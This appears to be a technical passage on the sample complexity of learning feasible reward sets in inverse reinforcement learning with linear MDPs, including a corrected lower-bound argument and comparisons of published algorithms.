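The structure they considered is the linear MDP, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used for ordinary reinforcement learning. A known feature map gives each state and action a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, with length at most 1. Transitions and rewards are linear in these features:

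pₕ(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a)·μₕᵢ(s′),

rₕ(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a)·θₕᵢ.

The learner doesn't know μ or θ. For example, if the features are non-negative and add up to 1, each μₕᵢ can be a probability distribution over next states, and every action then leads to a mixture of the same d distributions. A tabular MDP is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

With infinitely many states, μ still contains infinitely many unknown numbers, but the learner never needs all of them. Putting both formulas into the definition of the Q-function gives

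Qₕ(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a)·(θₕᵢ + Σ μₕᵢ(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′)),

where the inner sum runs over next states. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on s or a. For any policy, d weights per stage therefore describe the Q-function in every state.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues fits these weights by least squares and adds a bonus for rarely seen features. Its total loss in value over T steps, compared with an optimal agent, is at most Õ(√(d³H³T)), so the average loss per episode falls below ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) lowers the total loss to Õ(Hd√T), which corresponds to about d²H³/ε² episodes, and neither rate depends on the number of states S.

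A linear MDP restricts the environment and the reward but not the policy. This is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner chooses the policy, but in IRL the learner must also estimate the expert's policy.

### One unusual state

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) state the impossibility theorem for any metric on sets of rewards. For every PAC algorithm, there are linear MDPs with arbitrarily many states in which the algorithm needs at least S queries to the expert, where S is the number of states. The expert is deterministic, and the learner may ask what it does in any state.

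The proof uses a task with one stage, two actions and one feature. The feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the reward in every state is θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂, with θ between −1 and 1. There are no transitions to learn, and the task can start in any of the S states.

Expert 0 plays a₁ everywhere, which is optimal exactly when θ ≥ 0. Its feasible set is the interval from 0 to 1. Expert i plays a₂ in state i and a₁ in all other states. The other states require θ ≥ 0 and state i requires θ ≤ 0, so this single state reduces the feasible set to the zero reward, θ = 0. The two sets are 1 apart in Hausdorff distance, so no estimate can be closer than 1/2 to both.

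Experts 0 and i give the same answers until the learner queries state i. The learner can still succeed with fewer than S queries if it chooses at random which states to skip. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, it can skip 50 and still find the unusual state with probability 95%. The published proof concludes that the learner needs S queries because with fewer it skips some state, but this doesn't account for random choice.

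A careful version of the argument allows for this. Suppose the learner makes at most m queries, and let qᵢ be the probability that it queries state i when facing expert 0. These probabilities add up to at most m, so for some state qᵢ is at most m/S. Take that state as i, and let W be the event that the learner's estimate is less than 1/2 away from the interval. A PAC algorithm with ε below 1/2 produces W with probability at least 1 − δ when facing expert 0. The two experts give different answers only if the learner queries state i, so when facing expert i,

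P(W) ≥ 1 − δ − qᵢ ≥ 1 − δ − m/S.

For expert i, W is a mistake, so its probability must be at most δ. It follows that

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)S.

For δ = 0.05 this is 0.9·S, and for δ below 1/(2S) it rounds up to the published S. The features can't help, because they are the same in every state. The learner can infer from them that a₁ has the same reward in every state, but not that the expert plays a₁ in every state.

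### A shortfall of 1/S

Suppose the task starts in each state with equal probability and θ = 1. Expert i earns 1 unless it starts in state i, so its average return is 1 − 1/S, while the best possible return is 1. With a million states, the difference is one millionth. The definition of the feasible set still excludes this reward, and the learner has to search nearly all the states to discover that. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the expert to be exactly optimal in every state it visits.

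With linear rewards, few policies meet this demand. For example, with 20 states, two actions and three features in general position (no accidental alignments among them), only 382 of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies for a single stage are optimal under some nonzero linear reward. An expert with a real goal who makes one mistake will usually be following one of the other policies, for which the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

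Lazzati and colleagues also give a general condition for this collapse, which is that at every stage no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions. The condition as printed is not sufficient. Suppose the expert's action has feature 1/3 in one state and 1 in another, while the alternatives have 0 and 2/3. No threshold separates 1/3 and 1 from 0 and 2/3, yet the expert is optimal in both states under θ = 1. Optimality depends on the difference between the two features within each state.

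One might object that expert i has no goal, since only the zero reward makes it optimal. If every expert optimised a nonzero linear reward, a single query would be enough in the example above. With three features, however, the difficulty returns. Place the S states evenly around a circle, at angles αₖ. Let a₂ pay 0 and let a₁ pay

u + v·cos αₖ + w·sin αₖ

in state k, where u, v and w are the unknown weights. (Dividing the features by √2 keeps their length at 1.) Expert 0 is the only optimal policy when a₁ pays 1 everywhere. Expert i is the only optimal policy when a₁ pays

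½·(c − cos(αₖ − αᵢ))

for a constant c slightly below 1, because this is negative in state i and positive in all others. Every reward that is feasible for expert i pays at most 0 for a₁ in state i, so it is at least 1 away from the reward that pays 1 everywhere. The counting argument then gives (1 − 2δ)S queries again, although every expert now has a nonzero reward and is uniquely optimal under it.

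However, expert i's preferences in this example are very weak. With 1,000 states, no choice of c makes the expert's action better by more than about 0.000005 in both state i and the neighbouring states.

### Suboptimal experts and other structures

The 2025 paper extends the theorem to experts whose shortfall lies in a known range from L to U, using the same experts 0 and i. The table shows the feasible values of θ for 1,000 equally likely starting states when L = 0.

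| Largest allowed shortfall U | Expert 0 | Expert i | Distance between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 only | 1 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 to 1 | −0.0001001 to 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 to 1 | −0.001001 to 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.1001 to 1 | 0.0001 |

Once U reaches 1/S, the sets are only U/(S − 1) apart. The learner has to tell the experts apart only if ε is below half this distance, which shrinks as S grows. For a fixed ε, the proof therefore doesn't show that the number of queries must keep growing with S.

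In a linear MDP, the number of episodes need not grow with S when L = 0 and U is positive, if the inner distance is the largest entrywise gap. Suppose the learner estimates the expert's shortfall under every reward to within η and accepts the rewards whose estimated shortfall is at most U. An accepted reward then has a true shortfall of at most U + η. Scaling a reward down reduces its shortfall in proportion, so multiplying an accepted reward by U/(U + η) makes it feasible. Similarly, multiplying a feasible reward by 1 − η/U ensures that the learner accepts it. Neither step changes any entry by more than η/U, so η = εU is accurate enough. The learner can estimate the shortfalls this accurately by measuring the expert's return from demonstrations and finding the best possible return through reward-free exploration, and the number of episodes this takes doesn't depend on S. That number grows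 as 1/(εU)², so it increases without bound as U approaches zero.

A positive lower limit L makes the set hard to learn again. Let L = 0.1, with 1,000 equally likely starting states. If the expert plays a₂ in 100 of them, its shortfall under θ = 1 is exactly 0.1, so this reward is feasible. If it plays a₂ in only 99, no positive θ gives a shortfall above 0.099, and only negative values remain. The two sets are more than 1 apart, but the experts differ in one state. If the learner doesn't know where the expert plays a₂, the counting argument gives the same (1 − 2δ)S. (The published proof for L > 0 keeps θ = 1 in expert i's set even when its shortfall, 1/S, is below L. The example here avoids that error.)

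Lazzati and colleagues also sketch a proof of the bound for linear mixture MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are an unknown weighted average of known models. This structure leaves the rewards unrestricted. If the learner hasn't seen the expert's action in some state, it doesn't know which action must have the higher value there, and its estimate of the set can be wrong by a fixed amount. The bound also applies to problems with low Bellman rank, low eluder dimension or low Bellman eluder dimension, which are three measures of complexity. These classes allow much more general value functions, and they all include linear MDPs and therefore the hard examples.

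*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) cites as a key finding about feasible sets that sample complexity depends on the size of the state space. It notes that much other work assumes the true cost function belongs to a known class, which requires choosing suitable basis functions in advance. A learner in a linear MDP already has the correct features, yet still cannot learn the exact feasible set when the state space is large.

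### What the learner would have to know about the expert

If the learner knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits, the dependence on S disappears. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm with three steps:

1. Explore the environment with a method for reward-free exploration.
2. Fit the transition model to the collected episodes by least squares.
3. Return all linear rewards under which the expert's actions have the highest optimal Q-values in the fitted model.

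It needs

Õ(H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²)

episodes. The error is a Hausdorff distance whose inner distance adds up the gaps between reward entries over an episode, weighted by the visits of whichever policy makes the total largest, and adjusts for the size of the rewards.

As in the proof of the Lipschitz theorem, we adjust each feasible reward to offset the errors in the transition probabilities. This keeps the optimal Q-values the same, so the adjusted reward belongs to the estimated set. The resulting error is the fitted model's error in predicting V\*, the optimal value function under the original reward. In the tabular case, covering all value functions at once added a factor of S. Here d weights per stage determine V\*, so the factor is d.

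The stated rate leaves out a term of order H⁶d^(9/2)/ε, which exceeds the main term unless ε is below about 1/(H·d^(5/2)). With ten features (d = 10) and 12 stages (H = 12), this threshold is 0.00026. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is 2.5 × 10⁹ episodes and the omitted term is 9 × 10¹¹. An older exploration method needs H⁶d³/ε² episodes, or 3 × 10¹¹, so it has the better guarantee at this accuracy.

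The learner could realistically know the expert's policy if the expert is a program and the learner has a copy. If the expert is a human driver, no finite set of recordings would show the right action in every traffic situation, so the learner would have to infer the missing actions from similar situations.

Assuming that similar states have similar features isn't enough, because the one-feature example already satisfies this, with the same features in every state. Lazzati and colleagues consider a different assumption, that the features of the expert's chosen action change by at most a constant times the distance between states. Suppose the states in the example lie between 0 and 1 and the constant is 5. Switching from a₁ to a₂ changes the feature by 1, so states less than 0.2 apart must share an action, and about five well-placed queries are enough to learn the whole policy. If the states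 fill the interval without gaps, though, the expert can never switch actions. More generally, the number of queries is the number of small balls needed to cover the state space. In a ten-dimensional cube, the same spacing requires about 5¹⁰ queries, or nearly ten million.

Assuming that the expert prefers its action by a minimum margin would also help. Suppose that in a one-stage task, some linear reward makes the expert's action better than every other by at least κ in every state. If the states are grouped so that the features of each action differ by less than κ/(2√d) within a group, then the reward for each action varies by less than κ/2 within the group, because the weight vector θ has length at most √d in a linear MDP. The expert's action is therefore the same throughout the group, so one query per group reveals it. The number of groups depends on κ, d and A but not on S, although it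 can grow exponentially with d. This assumption excludes the circle example once S is large, as well as any expert who makes even one mistake.

A learner that estimates only one representative reward from the feasible set still needs to know the expert's policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) studies rewards at the centre of such sets and finds that estimating the centre correctly for an optimal expert is equivalent to identifying every state and state-action pair the expert visits. In the one-feature example, the centre is θ = 1/2 for expert 0 and θ = 0 for expert i, so the learner again has to find the unusual state.

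Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this requirement by fitting a single linear reward to demonstrations from an expert who randomises. Their guarantees hold even in continuous state spaces and don't require the demonstrations to cover every state. But the guarantees concern how well the fitted reward explains the expert's behaviour, not the set of all rewards that make a policy exactly optimal.

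### A set that no program can list

Lazzati and colleagues also object that the feasible set usually contains a continuum of rewards, so no program can output them all. They describe even their own algorithm for a known expert as impossible to implement for this reason.

This objection is weak for small problems, because a program can represent a set without listing its members. The interval from 0 to 1 takes two numbers to store, and a tabular feasible set takes a finite list of linear inequalities. Kim and colleagues search such a set by linear programming, with one variable for each reward entry and one for each state's value, or 2,400 variables for their 20 × 20 grid with five actions. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* likewise keeps a convex set of solutions, which makes further constraints easy to add.

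The list of inequalities grows with the number of states and actions, which is a separate difficulty in large problems. For high-dimensional tasks, Kim and colleagues replace the variables with neural networks and penalise violations of the inequalities. They check the inequalities only on state-action pairs in the data and give no sample complexity guarantee for this version.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, do obtain a guarantee. They work with costs instead of rewards, describe the feasible set with infinitely many linear constraints, and relax those constraints by ε. A cost meets the relaxed constraints exactly when the expert's total discounted cost is within ε·(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the minimum, or 11ε for γ = 0.9. To find such a cost, they restrict the search to combinations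 of chosen basis functions, draw a finite number of constraints at random and solve the resulting convex program. They add a normalisation constraint to exclude constant costs, which would make every policy optimal.

The method returns one cost function under which the expert is nearly optimal, with an error that also depends on how well the basis functions fit. The number of constraints it must sample grows exponentially with the combined dimension of states and actions. If a tenfold improvement in accuracy takes about 100 times as many constraints in two dimensions, it takes about 10¹⁰ times as many in ten. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small and medium-sized problems, and suggest that sampling constraints where the expert goes might scale better.

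A program could also avoid listing a continuum of rewards by taking one reward at a time and deciding whether it is in the feasible set, but this doesn't solve the problem of sample complexity. In the one-feature example, θ = 1 is feasible for expert 0 and infeasible for expert i, so reliably deciding whether θ = 1 is feasible still takes (1 − 2δ)S queries. If the learner only has to estimate how far the expert falls short of optimal under θ = 1, it can query randomly chosen states and count how often the expert plays a₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 queries give an estimate within 0.1 with probability 95%, regardless of the number of states.
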